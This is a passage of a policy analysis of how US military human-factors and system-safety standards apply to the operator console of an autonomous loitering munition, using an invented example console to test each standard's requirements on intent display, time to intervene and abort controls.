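On the example console, by contrast, the munition sets the pace, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects. The console does not breach these rules, since objecting to an attack is not data entry in the ordinary sense. Still, it is odd that the standard requires a keystroke to complete a form entry, while nothing in section 5.17 requires one before a strike.

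### The provisions on automation

Section 5.17 does not contain the words "autonomous" or "unmanned". It mentions automated systems twice, both times in cross-references. Paragraph 5.17.9.5.3 refers readers to section 5.12 for delays in remotely handled automated systems, and paragraph 5.17.23, on automated system displays, only refers them to 5.12.3.

Section 5.17 has a few rules for software that acts on its own initiative. Software should correct a user's error automatically only where the error has one possible solution and the user can see the correction and turn the function off (5.17.10.15). Software may offer help unprompted, but even a novice must be able to disable it with little effort (5.17.12.10.3). These functions are minor, and the rules were not written for target selection.

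The standard's approach to larger kinds of automation draws on research from the 1990s. Several of the automation provisions in revision G closely match the wording of FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US civil aviation regulator. The FAA chapter cites work on automation from 1997 and 1998. Its minimum requirements are that an automated system should:

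- keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output
- tell the user when the automation fails or degrades
- warn the user who manually selects a potentially unsafe mode
- leave the user free to perform manual tasks without interference
- allow manual override.

All five are "should" provisions, but the next is a "shall" provision that requires automated systems to prevent the removal of the user from the command role. If a weapon contract cites MIL-STD-1472, the company is bound by the wording of section 5.12, not the FAA's. The FAA list still shows what this kind of guidance calls for, and it suits the console much better than the general rules do.

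"Intent" is the most important word in the list. The label "Radar vehicle, 14 seconds" gives only the munition's output, which is what its software has concluded. The clearer message, that the munition will attack unless stopped, also gives its intent. Under the FAA wording, designers should provide this information whether or not the operator has entered a command, so it also applies to a weapon that acts unprompted.

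The "command role" provision is harder to apply. An operator who has drawn the search area and can stop any strike is arguably in command, but one with the same console and stop control and only three seconds for each decision arguably is not. The provision gives a tester no way to distinguish the two cases.

### The example console against the rules

The console operator needs six pieces of information to supervise the munitions. The table compares what section 5.17 of revision H and the FAA list provide for each.

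| What the operator needs to know | Section 5.17 of revision H | FAA list |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Demanded ("shall", 5.17.9.2), though perhaps only on request | Demanded as "mode" ("should") |
| The system's next action | Silent, unless the action follows from the operator's own entry | Demanded as "intent" ("should") |
| Limits of area and time | Implied by the rule that displays give context ("shall", 5.17.14.1.3) | Silent |
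| Target class | Implied by the rule on coding that identifies targets ("shall", 5.17.24.1) | Implied by "output" ("should") |
| Seconds left to stop an attack | Silent on whether to show them, detailed on how | Implied by "intent" ("should") |
| Behaviour when the link fails | Loss of the link implied by "availability" ("shall", 5.17.9.2); silent on what the munition then does | Loss of the link implied by "degradation" ("should"); what follows implied by "intent" |

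Section 5.17 has a clear "shall" only for the current mode, which an operator of almost any machine would need to know. The next action, the seconds left and the behaviour after a lost link matter mainly because the weapon proceeds by itself, and the general rules cover them incompletely or not at all.

The entries marked "implied" depend on how the company and the tester interpret a broad rule. For example, 5.17.14.1.3 requires each display of data to provide contextual information. A tester could say that a map of the munitions lacks context unless it shows the edge of the search area and the time the search ends. The company could reply that the map's scale and place names provide enough context. The rule on target coding has the same weakness. It requires the display to use colours, symbols or similar means to help the user identify targets, among other things, but does not require designers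 to distinguish a radar vehicle from a lorry with a dish on its roof.

The standard could also affect how the console presents the software's confidence, if the designer chose to show it. Displays must limit information to the precision the user needs to act or decide (5.17.14.1.2). A figure of "87.4%" would probably breach this rule, because no operator decides differently at 87.4% than at 87%. Even "87%" may be too fine if operators are trained to respond only to high, medium and low confidence. The rule would remove false precision, but it would not show whether the software is right 87% of the time when it reports 87%.

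### Whether general criteria are enough

One can reasonably argue that the general criteria are enough. The standard concerns human eyes, ears, hands and attention, which work the same way whether a missile follows a fixed program or a learned one. The FAA defines automation as a machine independently performing a function that a person used to perform. Choosing a target fits that definition, so rules on automation already apply to autonomous weapons, even if they don't mention autonomy. Some general provisions are also broad enough to cover autonomy. Paragraph 5.17.14.1.1 requires information clear enough for the user "to perform the intended mission". If the mission is to supervise six munitions, an operator who cannot tell what one of them will do next lacks that information.

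Broad wording also lasts longer, which matters for a standard that took more than eight years to get from revision G to revision H.

Almost any product can pass the broad provisions. Astro UXDS rated its kit of buttons, menus and tables "Compliant" with the paragraphs on the intended mission and on users' cognitive processes, although the kit has no mission or particular users until somebody builds an application with it. It marked many other paragraphs "Not Applicable" and explained that in many such cases the application's developer has to ensure compliance. The requirements that matter most for stopping an attack, on stopping a control process and on maximum response times, are among those left to the developer. A weapon company could assess itself in the same way, and a buyer would learn very little from its ratings for the broad paragraphs.

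A more basic objection is that many of the strictest rules in section 5.17 take effect when the user presses a key, enters a value or gives a destructive command. Users do less of this as autonomy increases. In a paper on highly autonomous warships from the engineering firm BMT, Frizell (2024) expects small crews to make the key decisions while the ship largely operates itself with minimal interaction. On such a ship, rules that depend on user input would rarely apply, and the crew would rely on the information the system gave them unprompted.

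Critics of the general criteria want requirements on a system's intent, the limits of its competence and the handover of control. The case for a rule on intent is strong, and the FAA list already includes the idea. The department could meet this criticism without a new theory of autonomy by making the display of intent a mandatory "shall" requirement wherever a weapon acts without a command.

The limits of a system's competence are harder to convey to the operator, and here it does matter that the system learned from data. The FAA's rule on failure and degradation works well for a sensor that stops sending or a radio link that drops, because the system can detect and report these faults. A classifier trained on images can mistake a lorry for a radar vehicle while every component works normally, so the system has no fault to report. The operator would need to know in advance that the software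 is unreliable in snow, for example, or against vehicles under netting, and would need an on-screen reminder when those conditions arise. The closest rule in section 5.17 requires built-in help to describe the system's capabilities (5.17.12.4), but an operator with 20 seconds will not open the help pages.

It is less clear that anyone could write a good design rule for this. A standard could easily require the display of confidence figures, but those from learned systems can be badly wrong, and a wrong figure may be worse than none. It seems more practical to require a list of the conditions in which the developers tested the software, and a warning to the operator when conditions fall outside that list. This would work for conditions the console can detect, such as darkness or snow, but not for a deception that nobody anticipated.

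Section 5.17 has rules on handover between people. When responsibility may pass from one user to another, such as at a shift change, the system must show the status of the alarms (5.17.7.2.10.2). If one user's work displaces another's, the displaced user must be able to resume without losing information (5.17.11.2). The section has no matching rule for when a machine hands a decision to a person, although the same needs arise. Suppose munition 5 cannot classify a vehicle and refers the decision to the operator. The operator has been watching munition 2 and needs to know where munition 5 is, what its sensors have detected, how long it can wait and what it will do if nobody responds. The FAA's provision for manual override would let the operator take over, but does not ensure that the operator knows enough to do so sensibly.

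The general criteria therefore adequately cover legibility, feedback and most questions of timing, and a console that ignores them should fail whatever its level of autonomy. But they are not enough for a weapon that acts when the operator does not respond. Older guidance on automation covers some of what is missing, and MIL-STD-882E and newer guidance on human-machine teaming may cover more if the contract cites them. For the example console, writing the missing items into the weapon's specification as "shall" requirements would be more reliable: the next action, the seconds left, the response to a lost link and the conditions in which the operator should distrust the label on the screen.

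## Which other US documents set requirements for autonomous functions?

MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard that Directive 3000.09 cites, is stricter about autonomous software than MIL-STD-1472 is. It requires a weapon program to identify how the weapon could cause an accident, and then analyse and test the software in proportion to the control the software has. Because it is a process standard, it does not specify what a screen must show. Two guides, one from the Pentagon and one from the research organisation MITRE, give more detail on what operators should see and be able to do, but they are only advisory unless written into a contract.

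### How MIL-STD-882E classifies software

The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) covers mishaps, meaning events that unintentionally cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. It would be a mishap if one of the example console's munitions destroyed a lorry that the software had mistaken for an enemy radar vehicle, but not if it destroyed an actual enemy radar vehicle, as the operator intended.

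A program normally rates a hazard by the probability of a mishap and its severity. Leaving aside environmental damage, the severity levels are:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million
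- Negligible: anything less.

The Department of Defense considers it "difficult at best" to determine how likely a single software function is to fail, and rules out estimates based on historical data. Programs therefore replace probability with a control category, which rates the software's control from 1 (the most) to 5 (none). Combining this category with severity gives a criticality index, shown in the last four columns of this table.

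| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
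| 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant | Issues commands that a controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, Influential | Gives the operator safety-related information, but a mishap will not follow if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, No Safety Impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

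A lower index means more work:

- Index 1: analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety
- Index 2: the same, without the analysis of the code
- Index 3: analyse only the requirements and architecture, and test in depth
- Index 4: carry out safety tests only
- Index 5: nothing further.

Like any military standard, MIL-STD-882E binds a company only through a contract. Once a contract requires it, all of its definitions and general requirements apply, even if the contract names no specific tasks. The general requirements include the software tables, which a program needs formal approval to replace with its own. Additional analyses, such as one that examines the hazards of each function, are required only if the contract lists them.

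The standard still lets a program leave index 1 tasks undone, including analysis of the code, but the program must then record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager decides whether to fund the tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment for an official with the authority to accept the risk. A representative of the weapon's users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

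### Does the operator count as a safeguard?

The directive and the standard define "autonomous" differently. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, while the standard classifies software by whether anything can stop it before it causes harm. The example console is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its attack software could belong in the standard's category 2, "Semi-Autonomous", if the operator is a safeguard.

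The operator is arguably one. The console gives an alert, 20 seconds and a stop control, so the designers have planned for someone to detect a wrong target and intervene.

Category 2 calls for "independent safety mechanisms", a term the standard does not define. In ordinary engineering usage, a safeguard is independent if it does not fail for the same reason as the thing it guards against. An operator who sees only the label "Radar vehicle" relies on the software whose mistakes they are supposed to catch. A live camera picture makes the operator more independent, but not completely, since snow on the camera could mislead both the operator and the software.

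The category's description also assumes that the system detects faults and notifies whoever must act. A misclassified lorry triggers no notice, so the operator has to find the error without help.

Time is also a problem when all six alerts arrive at once. The standard requires programs to assess hazards across all of a system's modes, so a program can't classify the software by its easiest case. A cautious engineer would put the attack software in category 1 unless the designers limited the number of simultaneous countdowns.

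For a weapon that can kill, categories 1 and 2 both give index 1, so the choice between them does not change the work required. The choice matters only for Critical hazards, such as a strike on an unoccupied friendly radar worth $5 million. For these, category 1 gives index 1, while category 2 gives index 2, which omits the analysis of the code. Since the same software could also kill someone, the company would have to analyse its code anyway.

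The work changes if the weapon cannot attack without approval, but approval alone is not enough for Category 3, which also requires redundant, independent protections against each hazardous condition. One such protection might be a second sensor that must detect radar emissions before the munition can dive.

| Weapon | Under Directive 3000.09 | Likely control category | Index if someone could die |
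|---|---|---|---|
| Console, one alert at a time, with a live picture | Autonomous, operator-supervised | 2 | 1 |
| Console, six alerts at once | Autonomous, supervision doubtful | 1 | 1 |
| Console where the operator approves each attack, with redundant checks on the target | Semi-autonomous | 3 | 2 |
| Fire-and-forget missile after launch | Semi-autonomous | 1 | 1 |

The two systems treat the missile very differently. Its guidance software probably belongs in the standard's most demanding category, because nobody can intervene after launch.

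### Why the screen is safety software

Category 2 also includes software that displays safety information requiring an operator's immediate action, if a failure or delay in that software would let a mishap happen. The console's alert and countdown fit this description, because an operator who sees the alert ten seconds late has lost half the time available to stop a wrong strike. Such a strike could kill someone, so the display software has an index of 1, and the company must analyse its code as thoroughly as the code that controls the attack.

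Category 4 applies only if no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap. The countdown display does not qualify, because the console depends on the operator to stop wrong strikes. A company that wanted to do less work could argue that the countdown merely informs the operator, which would put the display in category 4 with an index of 3, but that would be inconsistent with relying on the operator as a safeguard.

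The standard's wording on time is faulty. The display description assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, which literally means that the operator must never have time to spare. The intended requirement is presumably that the operator must have at least as much time as the response takes.

The Department of Defense also ranks the ways to reduce a risk, from most to least effective. On the console, the order might work out like this:

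1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design, such as munitions that only locate vehicles and carry no warhead.
2. Alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, for example by limiting the munitions to two countdowns at a time.
3. Add engineered features that interrupt the mishap, such as an automatic break-off when the radio link fails.
4. Add warnings, including the alert and countdown.
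5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a lesson on lorries with dishes on their roofs.

The ranking therefore makes training the last resort, which the directive does not. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, a program "should" avoid relying only on training and similar measures. This is a recommendation, but a safety engineer can cite the ranking when a program office prefers extra training to a new display.

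The program must also verify that each chosen measure is in place and validate that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. This requirement may improve the interface more than the software index does, because a program whose safety argument depends on the operator stopping wrong strikes needs evidence that operators can do so. The directive's phrase "readily understandable" does not explicitly require such evidence.

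All of this depends on someone identifying the hazard. The standard requires the hazard analysis to cover human interfaces and account for users' knowledge, skills and abilities, but it sets no limit on errors or reaction times. A safety team without a human factors specialist could list a frozen countdown as a hazard but overlook the hazard of giving an operator six decisions to make.

Analysing the code is also less informative when the software has learned from examples. An image classifier's code, unlike the code that draws a countdown, reveals little about which lorries the classifier will mistake for radar vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) acknowledges that learned behaviour is difficult to verify, but keeps the same level of rigour for AI. It recommends confining learned behaviour within known safe limits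 where practical.

### Change 1 and the planned revision

The current version of MIL-STD-882 is Change 1 to revision E, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists it as active and current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still cites revision E.

In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) says that Change 1 was meant to bring civilian harm into the safety process. The examples of what a program must identify and write into its specifications now include requirements for reducing civilian harm. The change also reworded the general section to make it contractually binding. Hales lists no change to the software tables.

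The plan behind Change 1 called for safety reviews to consider features such as a "pre-planned post-launch abort", which is similar to the console's stop control. The new wording that Hales quotes does not mention an abort function, so a program could comply with Change 1 without considering one, unless another requirement called for it.

The department has also considered replacing the standard with a civilian one. A working group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, a system safety standard from SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because the text gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people, and was not contractually binding.

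In their briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in revision E by October 2024. The briefing did not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether they include the operator's role as a safeguard. Revision F still needed a recommendation from the group and approval by the department's standardisation council.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities (2018) explain how to carry out the software work in a separate handbook, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*. The handbook is guidance and does not bind a company by itself.

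### Safety precepts for unmanned systems

The Pentagon's precepts guide supplements MIL-STD-882E with advice on autonomy. It replaced a 2007 guide. A 2015 briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, pointed out that the 2007 guide allowed autonomous systems to take over any function and did not ensure that a person was involved at any level.

The 2021 precepts are not binding by themselves. Nearly all are "should" statements, and their stated purpose is to influence designs without dictating them. Programs should record an engineering reason for any departure from a precept, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should approve the departure. The guide is not intended as comprehensive HSI advice. It predates the 2023 directive and refers to paragraphs of the 2012 edition.

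Several precepts nonetheless cover things that section 5.17 of MIL-STD-1472 leaves open. The Department of Defense advises that:

- operators should know, in every phase of a mission, when the system is using autonomous behaviour
- whoever controls several unmanned systems should be able to see the latest safety information for all of them at all times
- operators should be able to abort a mission where this is appropriate and feasible, through a function separate from the AI software
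- operators should be able to cancel a command efficiently and receive an acknowledgement of the cancellation
- the system should alert the operator to a detected fault in target classification and should not select or engage targets by itself.

The separate abort function would help if the console's attack software froze. The guide suggests that the abort function may need its own command pathway, so that one failure cannot disable both it and the normal controls. The precept on classification faults is less useful, because a system that misclassified a lorry with high confidence would not detect a fault. For uncertain cases, the guide suggests setting confidence limits for a learned model, rejecting any prediction outside them and passing the decision to a person.

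The Department of Defense guide's example of an abort switch could cause trouble when an operator has to stop several munitions at once. The switch requires two independent actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental use. That is sensible for one aircraft, but stopping six munitions individually on the console would take 12 actions in 20 seconds, or one every 1.7 seconds, with no time allowed for looking at the targets. The guide does recommend an interface efficient enough for the operator to complete both actions before a mishap, but it gives no time limit and does not discuss several aborts at once.

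The precepts are also unclear about whether the console should let munitions attack without approval. One precept allows weapons to fire with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified. A control entity can be a person or software, and the launch can count as the authorisation. Under this precept, the operator has probably consented by launching the munitions with the search area and target type already set.

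Another precept limits autonomous engagement to targets "predefined by an authorized human". Its detailed notes say the operator should validate any target the autonomy selects before the weapon engages it. The console doesn't require this validation and lets a strike go ahead if the operator doesn't respond. Both precepts refer to the directive's senior review, so a program could argue that approval at that level is sufficient. The guide favors human control over firing but doesn't make clear whether the console's design is acceptable.

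Civilian standards may eventually help with drone control stations. *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*, an unfinished project of the standards body ASTM, is meant to define minimum human factors requirements for stations whose crew cannot see the aircraft they control. It leaves requirements specific to controlling several aircraft, the console's hardest problem, to other documents. Even when finished, it would bind a weapon company only if a contract cited it.

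### MITRE's guide to human-machine teaming

The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for writing interface requirements for a particular system. Its publisher, MITRE, is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The guide's general requirements, drawn from a survey of research on how people work with automation, fall under ten themes: observability, predictability, directing attention, exploring possible solutions, adaptability, directability, calibrated trust, common ground, information presentation and the design process.

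The guide is not government policy. Its general requirements use "shall", but they bind a company only if a program office writes them into a contract. They are deliberately broad, and the guide warns that some contradict each other because no single system needs them all.

To choose and adapt the requirements, the design team interviews at least three to five experienced people in each role, usually for 90 minutes. The first half-hour covers the planned system, the person's job, the automation they already use and a difficult situation they have faced. The remaining hour is for detailed questions, such as when a system's behaviour confused them or what information they would want from the automation. The team then sorts the answers by theme and rewrites them as requirements or as short "user stories" about what a user wants and why.

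An experienced drone operator might say in an interview that the crew stops looking at the pictures and trusts the labels when several alerts arrive together. The team could classify this under calibrated trust, directing attention and adaptability. The table shows how the team might turn three of MITRE's general requirements into rules for the console.

| Theme | General requirement | Possible rule for the console |
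|---|---|---|
| Directing attention | Alert the operator "with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively" | Each alert shall give the operator at least 20 seconds to stop the strike |
| Adaptability | Sense the demand on the operator and adjust to it | No more than two countdowns shall run at once; the other munitions shall keep circling |
| Directability | Allow the operator to redirect, stop and control the automation | The operator shall be able to stop any munition without affecting the others |

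With a limit of two countdowns, an operator who took eight seconds to judge each picture could judge both targets before the countdowns ended. However, some radar vehicles might drive away while the munitions assigned to them waited.

Directability includes a group of requirements on the operator's "privilege" over system control. The operator must be able to override the automation and take partial or full manual control. The automation must not remove the operator from the command role, a rule that also appears in the FAA's guidance. The group also requires that the automation not prevent operators from exceeding normal operating limits when they consider it necessary. This makes sense for a pilot avoiding a collision, but it would be risky on a weapon because it could let an operator at the console send a munition beyond the area that the commander had approved.

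The guide also gives conflicting advice about authority. Designers should keep automation subordinate to the operator, but they should also consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. A gun that defends a ship from missiles may need that authority. It is harder to justify for the console, because its munitions can often circle while the operator decides.

McDermott and colleagues also tried out a set of questions for evaluating existing designs on a prototype for commanding several unmanned vehicles. The prototype could start group tasks, called "plays", by itself. These plays appeared on the screen without explanation, so users had to investigate why they had started. The evaluation also found that users needed easier and faster ways to cancel and recall plays. Both problems would be serious on a weapon.

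Interviews are good at revealing such problems, but they cannot establish how much time an operator needs. "Enough time" to intervene is almost as vague as the directive's "readily understandable". The 20 seconds in the console rule would still be a guess until the program timed trained operators telling real targets from false ones, first one at a time and then several at once.

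## What must a US weapon program do about its operators?

In the US, a weapon's program manager is initially responsible for finding out, for example, how long a trained operator needs to tell a radar vehicle from a lorry. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, issued on 1 April 2022, requires programs to analyse the operator's tasks, study likely errors and test the interface with users. The program largely decides how much of this work to do, and the instruction, like others, binds the company only through the contract.

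On 5 September 2026, after the department's recent reorganisations, the Department of War's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the instruction with its original date and no changes.

### What Instruction 5000.95 requires

Before 2022 the department's HSI policy took up two pages at the back of its general acquisition instruction, and the current policy is 16 pages long. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Capabilities-Based Assessment and Acquisition Workforce Resources* (Gaither, 2024), a briefing by the vice-chair of the department's HSI working group, quotes the current policy's main provisions and marks most of them as new.

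The duties fall on the program manager or on the service's "capability developer", the office that works out what the weapon is for. They must run an HSI program from the first user requirements until disposal. The program has to include at least these activities:

1. an HSI management plan, in whatever form the service prescribes
2. a human engineering design approach for the people who operate and maintain the system
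3. task analyses
4. an analysis of human error
5. modelling and simulation of the people involved
6. usability tests and other user tests, to inform analysis of the interface under operational conditions
7. management of HSI risks
8. a training strategy for leaders, operators, maintainers and support staff.

For the example console, the task analysis would divide supervision into steps: notice the alert, find the right munition on the screen, look at the picture, decide, and press stop or do nothing. The error analysis would identify what can go wrong at each step. An operator might stop munition 2 when the doubtful target belongs to munition 3, or might mistake the countdown for a deadline to approve the attack. User tests would show which of these mistakes people actually make, and the program would use risk management to track the serious ones until someone resolved them.

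The eighth activity covers "leaders" as well as operators, so a commander who never touches the console should get some training too.

Directive 3000.09 gives no numbers, but the instruction partly makes up for this by requiring the heads of the services and agencies to ensure that requirements for human performance include "feasible metrics". The program therefore has to say how it will measure the operator's performance. It might require that, with two countdowns running, trained operators stop at least 95% of the strikes they ought to stop. But the program chooses the figure. If early trials produced 70%, a hurried program office could cite the word "feasible" to justify writing 70% into the requirement.

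The instruction lists automation as one of several design considerations. The planning provisions that Gaither quotes do not mention autonomy or weapons that select targets. A program manager follows the same eight steps to buy the console as to buy a field kitchen.

A task analysis can describe watching six munitions as well as it can describe driving a truck. But an analyst who works from a list of the operator's actions may miss what happens when the operator does nothing, and none of the eight steps refers to that case or to a lost radio link.

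### Who approves the work

The heads of the relevant offices and services oversee and approve HSI management plans. For the console, that means the leaders of the service that wants the munitions, or someone acting for them. HSI specialists must take part in the working groups that write and review program documents. Their reports go to the service's leaders and inform the program manager's decisions, but the specialists cannot veto those decisions.

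A second instruction, from November 2020, gives related duties to the lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager. According to the Department of Defense's summary, *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023), this engineer must carry out "frequent and iterative" validation with end users and manage HSI risks throughout the program's life. The user trials must reflect defined operational conditions and the missions the service expects. If the service expected to send out six munitions together, testing the console in a quiet office with one alert at a time would not meet that requirement.

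The engineering plan for a larger program must have a section on specialist fields such as HSI, unless the official who approves the plan waives that section. A waiver would not cancel the separate HSI management plan, but it would remove material about the operator from the document that the program's other engineers use every day.

### Dividing the work between person and machine

Before designing any screens, designers list what the system has to do and assign each function to a person, the machine or both. This step, called function allocation, affects the operator more than any other decision.

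Under MIL-STD-46855A, the Defense Department's process standard for human engineering, the company decides early which functions to automate. It first works out what information the system must handle and estimates how much of it people could process, how quickly and how accurately. It then compares the alternatives and must consider the risk of a wrong decision under each, so that the design can spare people from deciding under uncertainty, time pressure or overload.

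The search is easy to assign to software, which can watch the console's six camera feeds for an hour without a break. Steering the dive is also a job for the machine. The contested function is deciding whether to attack a particular vehicle. Giving that decision to the operator would make the weapon semi-autonomous, so this seemingly routine engineering choice also determines the weapon's category under Directive 3000.09 and whether it may need senior review.

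The task analysis then tests whether the allocation is workable. Before the company builds hardware, MIL-STD-46855A requires it to compare the time each task takes with the time available, and to consider the order of tasks and whether several fall due at once. At eight seconds a picture, six simultaneous alerts need 48 seconds, but the munitions allow only 20. An analyst could find this fault, the console's worst, with simple arithmetic.

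To relieve the overload, the company could queue the munitions, the service could add operators, or the designers could let the software decide without asking the operator. A trade-off study that counted only speed and labour would tend to favour the last option, because software classifies a vehicle in a fraction of a second and costs little to run. Someone therefore has to include the directive's policy on human judgment in the study as a fixed constraint.

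Assigning each function to the person or machine that performs it better has another drawback, because the person is often left to monitor the machine. An operator who has seen two hundred correct labels in a row has to stay alert for the one that is wrong. People are bad at this, so a sensible study would count monitoring as a separate task with its own error rate.

The division of tasks between operator and machine may already be fixed by the time a company joins the program. If the service requires a munition that attacks radar vehicles "without operator input", the company cannot reopen that decision in its own study. This is the practical reason the department insists that HSI begin with the first user requirements.

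### Following one requirement into a contract

If the service wants its operators to be able to stop wrong strikes, that goal must pass through several documents before it binds the company.

A program's duties toward its operators begin in the requirements document, where the service states what the weapon must achieve. Some entries are key performance parameters, the few measures that senior officials treat as essential. Gaither's briefing shows that the department's format from 2021 put human systems integration (HSI) under "other system attributes". Two HSI domains, safety and force protection, also fed into a key parameter on protecting the force. Crew safety was therefore already tied to a key parameter, while an understandable screen became one only if the service chose to make it one. The *HSI Requirements Guide*, an older manual for people drafting such entries, lists dos and don'ts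 and gives sample requirements from approved programs.

The program office then writes a specification and a statement of work for the company. The specification sets requirements for the console, for example that operators must be able to stop each munition separately. The statement of work sets out the process standards the company must follow.

The office can cite MIL-STD-46855A, which covers human engineering, or SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), which covers HSI as a whole. MIL-STD-46855A may be enough for the screen alone. SAE6906A is more useful if the program also wants the company to work out how many operators the console needs and how to train them, since staffing can overload operators as easily as layout can.

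The program office next tailors SAE6906A. One appendix lists and numbers every "shall" statement, and another advises on matching them to the department's different ways of buying. The numbering makes tailoring quick, because an office can strike out a requirement by citing its number. It also lets a reviewer see that the office dropped a requirement such as task analysis and ask why, which is harder when a contract simply calls for "appropriate" human factors work.

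The last step is to list the reports that the company must deliver. A US defence contract has a contract data requirements list for this purpose, and a standard description sets out the contents of each report. The reports usually associated with MIL-STD-46855A include:

- a program plan, which says who will do the human engineering work and when
- a system analysis report, which covers the allocation of functions
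- a design approach document for the operator, which describes the screens and controls and the reasons for them
- a test plan and a test report.

A company may perform a task analysis because the standard requires one, yet have no duty to give the government the report if it is not on this list. The government's engineers would then learn about the 48 seconds during trials, after the hardware has been built. If they had the report, they could object while the console was still being designed.

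Contractors have little financial incentive to do this work. In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, a study of ten Pentagon software programs, Ratanaphruks (2026) writes that calls for bids frequently omit human factors requirements. Companies competing on price then leave the work out. A bidder that included three months of operator trials would look more expensive than a rival that didn't, and the buyer would have no contractual reason to prefer it. Ratanaphruks adds that traditional contractors often treat human factors as a compliance task inside a safety or systems department, where it has little influence over the design.

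### A scale for human readiness

Even a program with good reports needs a quick way to show officials how far along the work is. For hardware, engineers use technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. It runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in use. A weapon can score high on that scale even if its operators struggle to use it. Designers of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, assumed that soldiers would use it perfectly. Firing it took 18 steps, and the chance of destroying the target was about 30% lower with real operators.

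The Human Readiness Level scale is meant to expose that kind of gap. The levels come from *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (ANSI/HFES 400, 2021), a standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the professional body for the field. Judi See, a human factors engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, led the committee that wrote the standard and describes it as a simple scale that mirrors the one for technology. The console examples in the table are invented.

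| Level | What the program has done | On the example console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles of human performance | Studies show how fast people recognise vehicles from the air |
| 2 | Defined human-centred concepts and guidelines | One person will supervise several munitions |
| 3 | Set requirements for human performance and interaction | Operators must stop a stated share of wrong strikes |
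| 4 | Completed modelling, tests of single tasks and trade-off studies | A timeline compares 48 seconds of work with 20 seconds available |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Operators try the alert screen on a laptop |
| 6 | Matured the design and demonstrated it in a realistic simulation or setting | Operators run whole missions in a simulator |
| 7 | Tested and verified the design in an operational environment with representative users | Ordinary operators supervise real munitions on a range |
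| 8 | Tested, verified and approved the completed system in mission operations | The production console passes, and officials approve it |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in operations while monitoring human performance | The service records how operators do in the field |

The two scales are most informative when read together. If the munitions had reached technology level 7 after flying on a range but the console was only at human level 4, an official would know that nobody had yet watched an operator use the console. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army system in roughly this position. Its faults included incomplete task analyses, key functions that were hard to use, and the lack of a requirement that soldiers be able to carry the system.

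The scale is limited as a safeguard because it records which tests a program has completed but sets no maximum error rate for operators. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard defines the levels but not a process for producing the data behind a rating, and relies on an organisation's existing policies for that. Two programs could therefore both report level 6 even if one ran fifty simulated missions with six alerts at a time and the other ran one calm afternoon of testing.

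The Department of Defense adopted the standard in 2025. Its announcement, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), says that programs "can" apply the scale within their existing engineering and HSI work, and that progress on it "should" keep pace with technology readiness. It does not require any program to reach a given level before fielding, or even to determine its level. Adoption makes the standard easy for a program office to cite, but the office still has to cite it.

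Supporters expect that to happen. At a 2026 conference panel reported by Censer, See said that the department now treats human readiness as equal to technical readiness and that companies would follow "because it's going to be put on their contracts". This is a forecast by the person who led the writing of the standard, and the announcement is much more cautious. See called the Army the "poster child" for the scale, which suggests that the other services have done less with it.

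Congress has pushed a little harder. HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025) says that the annual defence act required the department to consider building the standard into its procedures and to report the human readiness level of every major program. HFES had lobbied for this for years, so it had reason to describe the result generously. Still, reporting to Congress would require major programs to determine their level. Cheap drones bought in small batches could be exempt if they don't count as major programs.

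### The duty in law

The law that assigns responsibility for HSI is older than its usual citation suggests. Section 902 of Public Law 116-92 (20 December 2019), which Gaither quotes, requires the secretary to "coordinate and manage" HSI through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

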